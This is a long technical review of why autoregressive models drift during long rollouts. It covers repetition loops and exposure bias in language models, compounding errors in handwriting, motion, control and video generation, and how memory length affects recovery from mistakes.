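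To find out why the model could not leave the loop, the researchers wrote the repetitions themselves. They took a sentence such as "I love oranges", placed copies of it in the history, and measured the probability of each word in the next copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, with up to 100 copies of each. With one copy in the history, more than 90% of the words had a higher probability than they did the first time. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. It rose even for the random strings, but it rose faster and further for ordinary sentences.

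Xu and colleagues think the model has learned to copy as a shortcut. Names and set phrases recur within real documents, so when the last few words match an earlier passage, the word that came next in that passage is often a good prediction. Once the model starts repeating itself, every copy adds another passage to match. Sentences that start with a high probability are the most prone to this repetition, and choosing the most probable word at each step tends to produce such sentences. Xu and colleagues say that Holtzman and colleagues had already noticed the same feedback in individual examples.

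In the two-state chain, the recovery rate r stays constant throughout an excursion, whereas in a loop it falls with each repetition. If each of the 13 words in the crater sentence has reached a probability of 0.99, a model that samples its words repeats the whole sentence with probability 0.99^13, or 88%. It will then produce about seven more copies on average before the loop breaks. A model that always takes the most probable word stays in the loop unless another word becomes more probable than the copied one. The same may be true of the rephrasing chains that alternated between "begin" and "start", which also used the most probable token at each step.

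When generated text falls into a loop, the model assigns each repeated word a high probability, so the entropy falls toward zero while the text becomes useless. A low average penalty on generated text is therefore evidence of quality only if the penalty on human text is about as low.

### Recovery from damaged histories

The entropy test shows that something changes over the course of a rollout, but not how much the model's own words worsen its later predictions. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by giving a transformer trained on Wikipedia a history made up of a 20-token prompt and either the real continuation or one the model had generated. They then compared the quality of the next 20 tokens. If generated histories make later text worse, the model should write better after a real one, and the advantage should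 grow as the history gets longer.

They found hardly any advantage from using real histories. One of their scores, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the generated text shares with real text. With histories of 20 to 60 tokens, BLEU was between 0.2% lower and 0.3% higher after real histories than after generated ones, which is within the random variation between runs. Histories of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. The advantage seemed to grow on one measure of diversity, but only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

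The researchers then deliberately damaged the histories. Shuffling the words of a real history lowered the model's BLEU score by 6% with 20 tokens of history and by 10% with 60, so the test can detect harm. But the drop was smaller if the model generated some text after the shuffled words before the measurement, and the more it generated, the smaller the drop. This effect, which He and colleagues call self-recovery, appears in the title of the version they published in 2021, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.

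BLEU can miss serious errors, because text can be made of common phrases and still make no sense. In one example, a generated history about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, led to a grammatical sentence in which he is chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flies Japanese Zero fighters. The study therefore also had people rate 250 continuations per condition from 0 to 5. After 60 tokens of history, the average score for quality was 3.61 with real histories and 3.59 with generated ones. For consistency with the preceding text, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80, a difference of about 3% that didn't grow with length. Some of this difference is probably unavoidable, since a flawed text is harder to continue consistently.

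A second experiment measured the predictions directly. This requires the true next-word probabilities, which are unknown for human text, so the researchers treated one trained transformer as the truth, generated a training set from it, and trained a smaller transformer on that set. They then compared the two models' probabilities after the same histories. One distance measure was half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all words, which runs from 0 to 1. After 60 tokens, the distance was 0.312 with real histories, 0.313 with generated ones and 0.481 with shuffled ones. The smaller model's predictions were far from perfect, but its own output made them hardly any worse. On a second measure, generated histories increased the distance by between 1% and 3%.

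He and colleagues acknowledge that a unigram model would easily pass the test, since history cannot affect its output. In the first experiment, both conditions also involve some self-generated text, because each new token is added to the "real" history too. Limiting the continuations to 20 tokens keeps this effect small, but it also means the results don't show what happens hundreds of tokens later.

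### Errors beyond the one-step rate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, studied longer rollouts and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each to a total of up to 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution. The error at each step is the tested model's extra log loss relative to this reference model, given the same history. The average error on real histories is ε, measured here in nats instead of as a probability of mistakes.

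If errors don't compound, an error of ε per step adds up to Tε over T steps. With plain sampling, the total was 39% higher than that. This excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues call this growth "near-quadratic", in line with the imitation-learning bound of T²ε, but the total error was far below the bound. For 512 steps, the bound is 512 times Tε, while an excess of 39% gives a total of 1.39 times Tε.

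The excess depended on how the model chose its words:

| Method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

ε is the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on how the model generates. The differences must therefore come from the histories that each method produces. In the first two rows, these histories consist largely of loops. (The caption of one of the paper's graphs puts the excess for the first method at over 70%.)

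The last sampling result is hard to reconcile with the entropy studies. Cao and colleagues found that plain sampling already produces too many unlikely words. Flattening the probabilities produces even more, yet it reduces the error by this measure. One possible explanation is that gibberish gives both models little basis for predicting the next word, so both spread their probability over thousands of words and the measured error is small even though the text is bad. The reference model was also trained by teacher forcing, so its predictions aren't reliable for histories very different from its training data. And because only the reference model had additional training on Wikipedia, some of the measured error may reflect the difference between Wikipedia and the wider web.

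Arora and colleagues also argue that perplexity doesn't reflect the accumulation of errors. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average one-step error, but only 0.40 with the average error on rollouts. The first correlation is high almost by definition, since the logarithm of perplexity equals the one-step error plus a constant. The second was computed over different lengths of text for a single model, so it shows that perplexity doesn't track the growth of errors along a rollout. Testing whether models with lower perplexity also drift less requires comparing many models, as Cao and colleagues did.

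### Do the results conflict?

The four studies used different measures and very different lengths:

| Study | What it measures | Tokens generated | Result with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Uncertainty of predictions | 700 | GPT-2's perplexity rises from 24 to 61 |
| Cao and colleagues | Uncertainty of predictions | Up to 1,024 | Entropy rises in all 19 models |
| He and colleagues | Harm from a generated history | Up to about 100 | 0% to 3% worse, with no clear growth |
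| Arora and colleagues | Disagreement with a reference model | Up to about 460 | 39% more error than Tε |

Length accounts for much of the disagreement. If the excess in the last row grows in proportion to length, an average of 39% over a 460-token rollout implies an average of only about 5% over the first 60 tokens, and about 10% at the 60th, where the excess is highest. That 10% is still more than the 0% to 3% that He and colleagues measured at this point, and they saw no clear upward trend.

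The remaining difference may arise because the measures weight very bad predictions differently. The distances that He and colleagues used have an upper limit, so a few rollouts that go badly wrong can't raise the average by much. The extra log loss and perplexity have no upper limit, so a few such rollouts can raise them steeply.

Both sides could therefore be right. Models may recover from most damage to the history within a few dozen tokens, while a few rollouts go wrong and never recover. Suppose, for illustration, that a rollout has a 0.0002 chance per step of derailing permanently. After 100 tokens, 2% of rollouts have derailed, which would be hard to detect in a test on short texts. After 1,000 tokens, 18% have, and the average entropy has risen considerably. The published averages don't show whether this happens or every rollout slowly declines. To find out, researchers would have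 to follow individual rollouts and record how many break down, when, and whether any return to normal.

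## Why are real-valued sequences less stable than text?

A language model's probabilities are never exactly right, but the words it samples are still ordinary words. Suppose a model gives "long" a probability of 0.06 after "I took a" when the true figure is 0.05. It will write "long" slightly too often, but its next input will be the same "long" that people write. When a model predicts real numbers, its errors become part of its next input. If a knee should bend to 30 degrees and the model outputs 30.4, its next input is off by 0.4 degrees.

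### Sampling a word and sampling a number

For text, let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-word probabilities and the true ones. We can pair each draw from the model with a draw from the true distribution so that the two are the same word with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the model's error doesn't change the history in 99 steps out of 100, so the calculations for text could treat a mistake as something that either happens or doesn't.

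That approach fails when the output is a number with a single correct value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that sees n exact points on an unknown curve whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has no chance of being exactly right anywhere else. If every inexact answer counts as a mistake, ε is 1, and the bound of T²ε bad steps is uninformative.

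Randomness in the data restores some of the protection. Two people writing the same letter move the pen differently, so a slightly wrong movement may still be one that a person could have made. Suppose the true next value follows a bell curve and the model predicts the same curve shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. The two curves overlap by 96%, so the error rarely matters. The overlap shrinks as each step contains more values. If 100 independent values are all shifted by that amount, the overlap is 62%, and with 10,000 values it is less than one in a million. A shift too small to notice in any single value can therefore put a whole video frame outside the range of real ones.

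Most errors in a high-dimensional space also point away from the data manifold. A colour frame of 832 by 480 pixels has about 1.2 million numbers. If real frames could vary in 1,000 independent directions around a given image (an invented figure), a random error would have less than 0.1% of its squared length along those directions. The rest would move the image away from real frames. A trained model's errors aren't random, so this example only illustrates how few directions keep a frame realistic.

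A real-valued prediction can also be an average of different outcomes. If half the recordings show a walker turning left and half show one turning right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which may match neither. A language model that gives "left" and "right" equal probability still outputs one or the other.

A history made up of valid symbols can still be abnormal, however. Graves also trained a network on raw Wikipedia files, one byte at a time. Its output closed brackets and quotation marks correctly and kept to the layout of an article over hundreds of steps, but the text made no sense beyond short phrases. Repetition loops also consist entirely of valid words. Discrete symbols protect a rollout from small numerical errors, but not from an unlikely choice or a bad combination of likely ones.

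### Handwriting

Graves's handwriting experiment shows how long a real-valued rollout can remain stable. Graves trained the network on about 10,700 lines of handwriting, and it samples each pen movement from a mixture of 20 Gaussians. Each letter takes more than 25 steps, so even a short word requires about a hundred correct predictions in a row.

The bell curves were narrow during a stroke and much wider at the end of one, because the whiteboard didn't record the pen's movement in the air. An error of a given size therefore matters more within a stroke, where the pen's movement naturally varies less.

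Graves compared three versions of the network on lines held out from training:

| Network | Log loss per line (nats) | Squared error per point |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | −1,025.7 | 0.40 |
| Three layers | −1,041.0 | 0.41 |
| Three layers, noise added to the weights in training | −1,057.7 | 0.41 |

The last version appeared to produce the best samples, although its squared error was no lower than that of the others. Squared error measures only the distance to the recorded movement, while log loss also depends on whether the network assigns the right amount of probability to other movements. Generation samples each pen movement from the network's predicted distribution, so the whole distribution matters.

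The published samples are each 700 steps long, about one line of writing. They contain recognizable letters and short words such as "of" and "the", along with plausible made-up ones such as "eald" and "bryoes". The lines are gibberish, but the network keeps forming letters to the end. The experiment didn't measure how quality changed along the line, so it shows only that a network of this kind can run for 700 steps without breaking down.

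The choice of input probably helped. The network receives pen movements instead of positions, so a line slipping a centimetre down the page doesn't by itself make the inputs unfamiliar. In a second experiment, Graves also gave the network the text to write. Unlike the pen movements, this text is an input that the network's own errors cannot corrupt. Squared error fell to 0.23, and some samples were indistinguishable from real handwriting to the naked eye. The style varied widely between samples but stayed fairly consistent within each one.

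### Human motion

Models of human motion predict dozens of joint angles at each step, and their rollouts tend either to freeze or to drift into unrealistic poses. *Recurrent Network Models for Human Dynamics* (Fragkiadaki, Levine and colleagues, 2015) compared several models trained on motion-capture recordings of actors walking, eating and smoking. Each model had to continue recordings of an actor it had not seen. A three-layer recurrent network had the lowest error over the first fraction of a second, but soon settled into the average pose and stopped moving. A conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of model, also began smoothly but drifted into poses no person would adopt. The paper's own network, which added layers before and after the recurrent ones, was slightly less smooth at the start but kept moving realistically for much longer.

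The frozen network resembles a model whose stretching factor L shrinks differences between histories, while the network that drifted away resembles one whose L enlarges them. Freezing is hard to escape because once the output stops changing, every new input looks like the last one, and the recent history contains no sign that the person should start walking again. Both recurrent networks were trained with noise added to their inputs. Fragkiadaki and colleagues report that without this noise, small mistakes accumulated and the poses quickly became unnatural.

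They measured errors only up to 560 milliseconds ahead, because people move too unpredictably for longer comparisons with a recording to mean much. The usual error measure can also give a realistic walk that is out of step with the recording a worse score than standing still. Suppose a knee's angle follows a regular wave with amplitude A. A model that holds the knee at its average angle has a mean squared error of A²/2. A model that generates a perfect swing, but starts at a random point in the cycle, has a mean squared error of A² on average, twice as much.

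Martinez, Black and Romero (2017) found in *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* that repeating the last observed pose gave a lower short-term error than the leading recurrent networks, including both of those from 2015. The networks' predictions already jumped away from the recording at the first generated frame, so this result isn't mainly evidence of compounding. Martinez and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the added noise, which made long rollouts more stable but the first predictions worse.

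Their own network, which received its own predictions as input during training, predicted velocities instead of poses. To continue a motion smoothly, it only has to output a velocity close to the right one, whereas a network that outputs poses has to reproduce the current pose accurately before it can change it. But velocity errors add up in the pose, as errors in pen movements do on the page, so the researchers still measured the training error on the resulting joint angles.

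### Weather and fluids

Learned weather and fluid simulators predict quantities such as wind, temperature or velocity at every point on a grid, then use that forecast as the input for the next step. The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so even a perfect model's forecast would eventually diverge from the recorded weather. Drift, as used here, is a further problem in which the forecast stops looking like weather at all, for example because it becomes blurred or fills with noise.

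One explanation is that the models learn fine detail poorly. Suppose large weather systems account for 99.99% of the variation in a map and small eddies for the remaining 0.01%. Leaving out the eddies would add only 0.01% of the total variation to a model's squared error, so training on that error does little to correct the omission. But large and small scales in a fluid exchange energy, so missing or false eddies gradually change the large systems too. An error that is tiny in a one-step test can therefore substantially change a long rollout.

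### When a controller copies an expert

Simchowitz and colleagues proved how bad compounding can become when a controller's actions are real numbers, even under conditions that seem favourable. The expert's action depends smoothly and deterministically on the current state. The system is stable, so the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially with or without the expert steering. The learner sees n recorded runs, but doesn't know how the system responds to actions and cannot practise on it.

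The theorem covers controllers that the paper calls simple. Such a controller looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The researchers construct a family of problems in which a learner can match the expert's actions on the recorded runs with a small error ε. For every method that produces simple controllers, however, there is a problem in the family on which the expected cost in use is at least proportional to

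min(1.05^T × ε, constant)

The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 after 100 steps. The constant appears because costs have an upper limit, and it is smaller for controllers that can react more sharply to changes in the state.

Instability can arise in a stable system because the controller's reactions become part of the loop. The proof uses two systems, A and B, that the learner cannot tell apart from any of the recordings. Near the resting point, the recorded states move only forward or backward. Left alone, both would damp a sideways deviation, but copying the expert's forward and backward corrections removes some of the damping in A. For one choice of the construction's parameters, a small sideways deviation is then multiplied at each step by

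1.5 + a in system A, and −0.875 + a in system B

where a is the controller's reaction to the deviation. The expert uses a = −1.5 in A and a = 0.875 in B, which removes the deviation in one step. The recordings never show the expert correcting a small sideways deviation, so the learner has to choose a without knowing which system it is in. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.1875 in both systems, or about 31 times over 20 steps. Doing nothing at all would be safe in either system, but it would not copy the expert.

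If the system is unstable without the expert's steering, the guaranteed error grows as 2^T × ε, up to a ceiling, for every possible controller, even one that remembers the whole history. This result requires the state to have enough dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

In stable systems, several kinds of controller can escape the lower bound's construction:

- A controller can commit to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between, a practice known as action chunking. During a chunk, its reactions can't amplify the error, and the system's own stability reduces it.
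- It can use randomness that depends on the state. Take a simplified system in which one of two opposite corrections is right but the controller doesn't know which. If it picks between them at random each time, it has a one-half chance of cancelling the error completely. A wrong pick makes the error larger, but the chance that any error survives t steps is only 1 in 2^t.
- It can react abruptly instead of smoothly, for example by switching between the two corrections according to the size of the error.

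Simple imitation also avoids exponential error growth if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough around the usual path, even in a system that needs the expert's steering to stay stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested a simulated version of the stable construction. Controllers trained by ordinary imitation performed worse in use as training continued, even though their error on held-out expert data was falling. Over long runs, purely random actions led to less error than any of the learned controllers in the comparison. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary imitation, and when combined with action chunking, their error did not grow exponentially.

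The theorem doesn't apply directly to handwriting or video, because it depends on the learner not knowing how its actions change the state, whereas a generator's output is just added to the history. But it does show that a rollout can become unstable even when the environment is stable and the learner copies the expert accurately.

### Turning numbers into tokens

Rounding real values to discrete symbols does not necessarily make generation stable. Many robot controllers built on transformers divide the range of each action into bins and predict a bin as if it were a word. But the true action usually differs from the value that represents its bin, so rounding adds another error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also compound exponentially.

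Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the error from rounding actions grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps T if two conditions hold. The system must be stable, and nearby states must lead to nearly the same probabilities over the rounded actions. The second condition is stricter than ordinary smoothness. A deterministic controller's intended action may change only slightly between two states, but if the change crosses the edge of a bin, the rounded action jumps. Randomness in the expert's actions can make the probabilities shift gradually instead.

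The choice of bins also matters. A set of representative actions learned from data can have a small average rounding error on the expert's runs and still break the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses. Simple bins of limited width are less prone to this problem. More training data improves the predictions but leaves the rounding error unchanged. Text is therefore more stable less because it uses symbols than because a small change in the model or the history usually changes the next symbol's probabilities only slightly.

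### Video

Most long-video generators produce a few frames at a time and condition each new chunk on earlier ones. They usually work on a compressed version of the frames, which still contains thousands of numbers. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU*, a 2026 paper on a controllable video generator, lists the usual symptoms of drift.

The ABot-World Team lists falling picture quality, characters whose identity changes, motion that stalls and, eventually, static frames. *TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) shows examples of shifting colours, stray lens flare and unnatural movement. Video rollouts, like those of human motion, can either freeze or break down.

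Researchers measure this in several ways. Fréchet Video Distance compares the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of real ones, so it doesn't show when a particular video went wrong. Shaulov and colleagues instead compare each chunk with the one before it, patch by patch, and flag a chunk if its most changed patches differ by far more than is usual for that video. This method detects sudden damage but could miss a colour shift that grows slightly with every chunk.

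*LongForcing* (2026) uses a score that compares each second of a video with the video's first five seconds. Half of the score is the fall in a rating from a model trained to predict human preferences. The other half is split equally between three visible faults: oversaturated pixels, pixels with a colour value close to its minimum or maximum, and sharp colour edges that don't match edges in brightness. Each part has a cap. For example, the part for extreme colour values reaches its cap when the share of affected pixels has risen by 48 percentage points. A score of 0 means no deterioration on any part, and 100 means all four have reached their caps.

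The researchers compared two versions of a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on its own rollouts of about 5 seconds and the other on its own rollouts of about 20 seconds. After 59 seconds, the average score over 20 videos was 67.5 for the version trained on shorter rollouts and 31.9 for the other, and the gap had widened over time. For interactive videos, in which a user's commands control the movement, the scores were 64.8 and 49.0. In blind comparisons covering both kinds of video, 20 people preferred the version trained on longer rollouts in 72% of their judgments and the other in 16%, which suggests that the score reflects something viewers notice.

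The errors also had a consistent direction. As the rollout continued, the average value of each channel in the compressed video moved further from its early level. In the version with shorter practice, particular channels tended to move the same way across 20 videos. Random errors would mostly cancel in such an average, so a systematic bias seems to be pushing the rollouts towards the same kind of fault, such as excessive saturation.

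A score based on deterioration has a blind spot, because a video that freezes on a good frame hardly deteriorates at all. *LongForcing* therefore reports motion separately. On a benchmark of 30-second videos, it compares its generator with three others, LongLive, Self Forcing and Causal Forcing:

| Generator | Consistency of the subject | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 98.4 | 38.9 |
| Self Forcing | 97.8 | 41.9 |
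| LongForcing | 97.4 | 60.9 |
| Causal Forcing | 96.2 | 75.5 |

The systems rank in opposite order in the two columns. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, but a subject that barely moves is easier to keep consistent, so a high consistency score alone is weak evidence that a system doesn't drift. The paper also shows snapshots from interactive rollouts lasting up to 24 hours, but its drift curves stop at one minute.

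## Why does a short memory make mistakes harder to recover from?

A model can recover from a mistake only if its input still shows what a normal continuation would be. Graves argued in the introduction to his 2013 paper that if a network predicts from only the last few steps, and it generated those steps itself, it has "little opportunity to recover from past mistakes". With a longer memory, it can also use the steps from before the mistake.

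Suppose a story about a weekend in the mountains reaches the words "I took a long of". A model with a two-word window has only "long of" as input. It may soon produce normal English again, but it will return to the subject of mountains only by chance. If the earlier paragraphs are still in the window, they make words about mountains more likely, however odd the last few words are.

Other researchers had proposed adding noise to a model's predictions before feeding them back in, to make the model more robust to surprising inputs. Graves believed that better memory was "a more profound and effective solution". Noise in training prepares a model for damaged inputs, while memory supplies information that those inputs lack. His paper doesn't compare the two remedies, and none of its experiments varies only the length of memory.

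### A sequence that loses its level

An invented example shows the effect without a neural network. Each real sequence has its own fixed level, such as the size of one person's handwriting or the pitch of one person's voice, and each value is that level plus an independent random deviation with standard deviation σ. Because the level differs between sequences, the model has to estimate it from the history. It averages the last k values and draws the next value from a normal distribution with that mean and the correct standard deviation, σ.

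The model predicts well from real histories. The average of k real values typically misses the true level by σ/√k, which adds 1/(2k) nats per step to the log loss, or only 0.05 nats for k = 10.

In a rollout, the model averages its own values, so a random deviation in one value shifts the centre of the next ones. To find the lasting effect, give the newest value in the window a weight of k, the one before it k − 1, and so on down to 1 for the oldest. When a new value arrives, it enters with weight k and each of the k older values loses one unit of weight. The weighted sum therefore changes by k times the difference between the new value and the average of the previous k. That difference is the new random deviation. The weights add up to k(k + 1)/2, so dividing by this total gives

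change in the weighted average = 2/(k + 1) × the new deviation

The deviations are independent, so these changes add up as a random walk. After T steps, the level has typically moved by

drift = 2σ√T/(k + 1)

If a model instead averages the whole history, each new value counts for less than the one before. When the rollout starts from 100 real values, the first generated value moves the average by 1/101 of its deviation, the next by 1/102, and so on. The squares of these fractions add up to slightly less than 1/100, even over an infinite rollout, so the typical drift stays below 0.1σ.

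| Values the model averages | Extra log loss on real histories (nats per step) | Drift after 1,000 steps | Drift after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.5 | 32σ | 100σ |
| Last 10 | 0.05 | 5.7σ | 18σ |
| Last 100 | 0.005 | 0.6σ | 2σ |
| Whole history, from 100 real values | 0.005 or less | 0.1σ | 0.1σ |

(The drift figures leave out the error in the model's first estimate of the level, which is about 0.1σ when it comes from 100 real values.)

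With a window of ten values, no single step looks wrong, because each value is within the normal spread of the ones before it. But after 1,000 steps the level has drifted nearly six standard deviations from where it started. The topic or style of a text can drift in the same way, as can a character's identity in a video. Extending the window from 10 values to 100 makes the drift nine times smaller but improves the log loss by only 0.045 nats per step, so the loss is a poor guide to how much a model will drift.

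Suppose that, in the same example, ten values in a row come out 10σ too high. With k = 10, they fill the window, and the rollout continues around the wrong level. With k = 100, later values settle about 1.9σ too high, and with the whole history of 100 real values, about 0.9σ too high. A better model would ignore the ten odd values, but it would have to compare them with older ones to recognize them as odd.

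The rollout drifts without limit because the model is assumed to have no information about which levels are common in real sequences. With that information, its predictions would lean slightly towards the common levels, and the rollout would wander among realistic ones. If all sequences had the same level, the model could store it in its parameters and wouldn't need the history. Some sequences also need very little memory. For example, the next position of a frictionless pendulum depends only on its current position and speed, so two recent positions are enough to predict it. When steps outside the window do matter, a short-window model can't reproduce the real sequences with any parameters, so the limited window is a form of misspecification.

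### Text from models with a fixed window

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon generated English with increasing amounts of memory. When each letter depended on the two before it, the result began "IN NO IST LAT WHEY". When each word depended on the one before it, the sample included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon observed that the samples had reasonably good structure over about twice the range of the memory used to make them.

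Because the letter and word frequencies came from real English, the predictions were about as good as the window allowed. The text becomes incoherent within a few words because each choice ignores everything before the window, but it doesn't get worse with length. A model with exactly the right probabilities for its window will produce each pair of words as often as real text does, however long it runs.

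Goldberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, a notebook from 2015, did a similar experiment on a computer. The model counts which character follows each string of n characters in 4.6 million characters of Shakespeare, then generates text from those counts. The training text was the same each time, and only n changed:

| Characters in the window | Part of the generated text |
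|---|---|
| 2 | "Fare sid on Che as al my he sheace ing." |
| 4 | "Will comfited our flight offend make thy love" |
| 7 | "Hath he call you I bear; the admiration; but young." |
| 10 | "Madam, in great extremes of passion as she discovers it." |

Source code from the Linux operating system was harder. Goldberg considered the output "pretty much junk" with 10 characters of memory and quite good with 20, except that the brackets and indentation were still often wrong. Closing a bracket correctly depends on the opening bracket, which may be hundreds of characters back. One 5,000-character sample begins as a file about handling interrupts and goes on to fragments about freezing processes, audit logs, load averages and tracing.

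These models cannot encounter an unfamiliar history, because every string they generate also occurs in the training text, so their failures come from missing information, not exposure bias. The improvement with larger n comes partly from better memory and partly from copying. Many 20-character strings occur only once in the Linux file, and after such a string the model can only reproduce what came next.

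### Did Graves's text network use its memory?

The Wikipedia network in Graves's paper had a much longer memory. It used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with cells that can hold information over many steps. During training, Graves reset the network's internal state only once every 10,000 characters, so information from thousands of characters back could still influence a prediction. The network's correctly closed brackets are good evidence of memory, because the text inside brackets usually doesn't reveal that a bracket is open.

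Other results suggest that the network made limited use of the distant past. Although its state lasted for 10,000 characters, the training signal went back at most 100, so the network had no direct way to learn what would be useful later. When Graves let the network keep adjusting its weights while reading the validation text, its log loss fell from 1.67 to 1.33 bits per character. He thought this was probably because some words are much more common in one article than in another. If so, the network's state had not captured all the useful information about the article in the text it had already read.

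The generated sample also mentions missiles repeatedly over four pages. The last complete article in the training data was about intercontinental ballistic missiles, and Graves attributed the missile vocabulary to that article's influence on the network's weights. The sample would probably have kept returning to missiles even if the network had forgotten its own earlier sentences, so the repetition is weak evidence that the network remembered its topic.

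### Measuring how much of the past a model uses

Braverman and colleagues proposed a way to measure a language model's memory. It compares how uncertain the next word is when only the last τ words are known with how uncertain it is when the whole history is known:

I(τ) = H(next word | last τ words) − H(next word | whole history)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction. If words further back than τ make no difference, I(τ) is zero.

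The second term is easy to compute, but the first requires averaging the model's predictions over many histories that end in the same τ words. For τ = 30, even two histories rarely share the same ending. The researchers therefore trained separate networks whose state was reset every τ words, and used the log loss of these networks in place of the first term. After a small correction to the original model, this gives an upper bound on I(τ).

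For an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, the upper limit was 0.62 nats for τ = 5, 0.42 for τ = 10 and 0.21 for τ = 30. Knowing the words more than five back therefore reduces perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices, by at most 46%, and knowing the words more than 30 back reduces it by at most 19%.

Older words can matter in a rollout even when I(τ) is small. Braverman and colleagues measured memory on real text, where the most recent words are usually a reliable guide. After a mistake, the recent words may be misleading, and the older words become more valuable. In the example with levels, everything before the last ten values improves predictions by only about 0.05 nats per step on real histories, yet a model that can't see those earlier values drifts by 5.7σ in 1,000 steps.

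### Sound and games

A window of thousands of steps can still be short. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) generated audio one sample at a time, at 16,000 or more samples per second. Its speech model had a window of about 300 milliseconds, which is some 4,800 steps but only two or three speech sounds. When given no text to read, the model produced smooth, natural-sounding speech made of nonexistent words.

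For music, the researchers found a larger window "crucial" to getting samples that sounded musical. Even with a window of several seconds, the genre, instruments, volume and sound quality changed from one second to the next. The example with levels predicts this kind of wandering, but the researchers judged the samples by ear and gave no numerical comparison of window lengths.

Information from outside the rollout can make up for a short memory. When van den Oord and colleagues used the model to read text aloud with a window of 240 milliseconds, it sometimes stressed the wrong words. The problem disappeared when they also supplied the pitch of the voice over time, predicted by a separate model on a coarser time scale. Like the text that guided Graves's handwriting network, the predicted pitch is unaffected by the generator's own mistakes.

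*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) tests how memory length affects GameNGen, a system that simulates the video game *Doom* by generating each frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. The researchers trained seven versions with between 1 and 64 past frames. Going from one frame to two reduced the squared error by about 22%, presumably because a single frame doesn't show how things are moving, but going from 4 to 64 reduced it by only about 2%. However, the test seems to have measured predictions from recorded frames, and a longer memory may help more when the recent frames contain errors.

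The full system could use only a little over three seconds of history, but it remained stable for much longer. People who saw three-second clips of the simulation and the real game side by side could not tell them apart, even when the simulation had been running for 5 to 10 minutes. One reason is that *Doom* displays the player's health, ammunition and weapons on the screen, so this information is available in every frame. When the screen doesn't show enough, the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If the player keeps shooting, for example, it may add an enemy, because shooting in that data usually meant that an enemy was there.

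GameNGen also provides some evidence against Graves's preference for memory over noise. The model was trained with noise added to the frames in its history, and a version trained without this noise deteriorated quickly after 10 to 20 generated frames. If that version started from a full recorded history, its 64-frame window still contained more than 40 real frames when it began to deteriorate. Real frames in the window therefore don't guarantee stability if the model relies too heavily on the latest frames.

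### Video without its opening frames

Long videos soon exceed what a generator can keep in its window. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in video generation, describes what tends to go wrong when a model has only recent frames to work from. A character may leave the picture and return with a different face. A room may have a different layout when the camera turns back to it, and a door that someone opened may be closed again. These failures could occur even if every frame looked perfect, because the model no longer has the information needed to avoid them.

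Gradual changes in colour, texture or lighting are closer to error compounding, with no older frame available to correct them. But Chen and colleagues caution that each of these problems can have causes other than missing memory. For example, a model that represents motion poorly can produce some of the same symptoms.

Experiments that change only the window can separate these causes. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory*, tested two video generators, LongLive and Self Gradient Forcing, that normally keep a few opening frames in view along with the most recent ones. While the generators produced new frames, the researchers replaced the opening frames with additional recent ones. The models' weights and the number of frames in view stayed the same. The table shows the results for 48-second videos:

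| Generator | Frames in view | Change in colour saturation | Similarity to its own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | Opening and recent | 5.1% | 0.097 |
| LongLive | Recent only | 25.7% | 0.012 |
| Self Gradient Forcing | Opening and recent | 3.4% | 0.140 |
| Self Gradient Forcing | Recent only | 25.3% | 0.003 |

The last column compares the late part of each video with its own opening and with the openings of other videos made from the same prompt. A score of zero means the late part resembles its own opening no more than it resembles the others. Without the opening frames, the videos lost almost everything that distinguished them from other videos of the same scene.

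This is strong evidence that how far back a window reaches can matter more than how many frames it contains. The result is close to Graves's argument, except that the opening frames were also generated, so a reference doesn't have to be real data to be useful, as long as it dates from before the drift. The experiment may overstate the benefit, however, because both generators always had opening frames in view during training. Removing those frames makes the input unfamiliar as well as shortening the memory, and a generator trained without them might have coped better.

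*Vorch-Streamer* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that generates videos of people with sound. With three recent blocks of frames in view, the model's drift score was 0.159. Adding one block from the start of the video lowered the score to 0.038, and adding three gave almost the same result. A score for how consistent the person's face stayed rose from 0.28 with no opening blocks to 0.59 with one and 0.64 with three. Most of the benefit came from adding the first opening block, although this test also changed the window without retraining the model.

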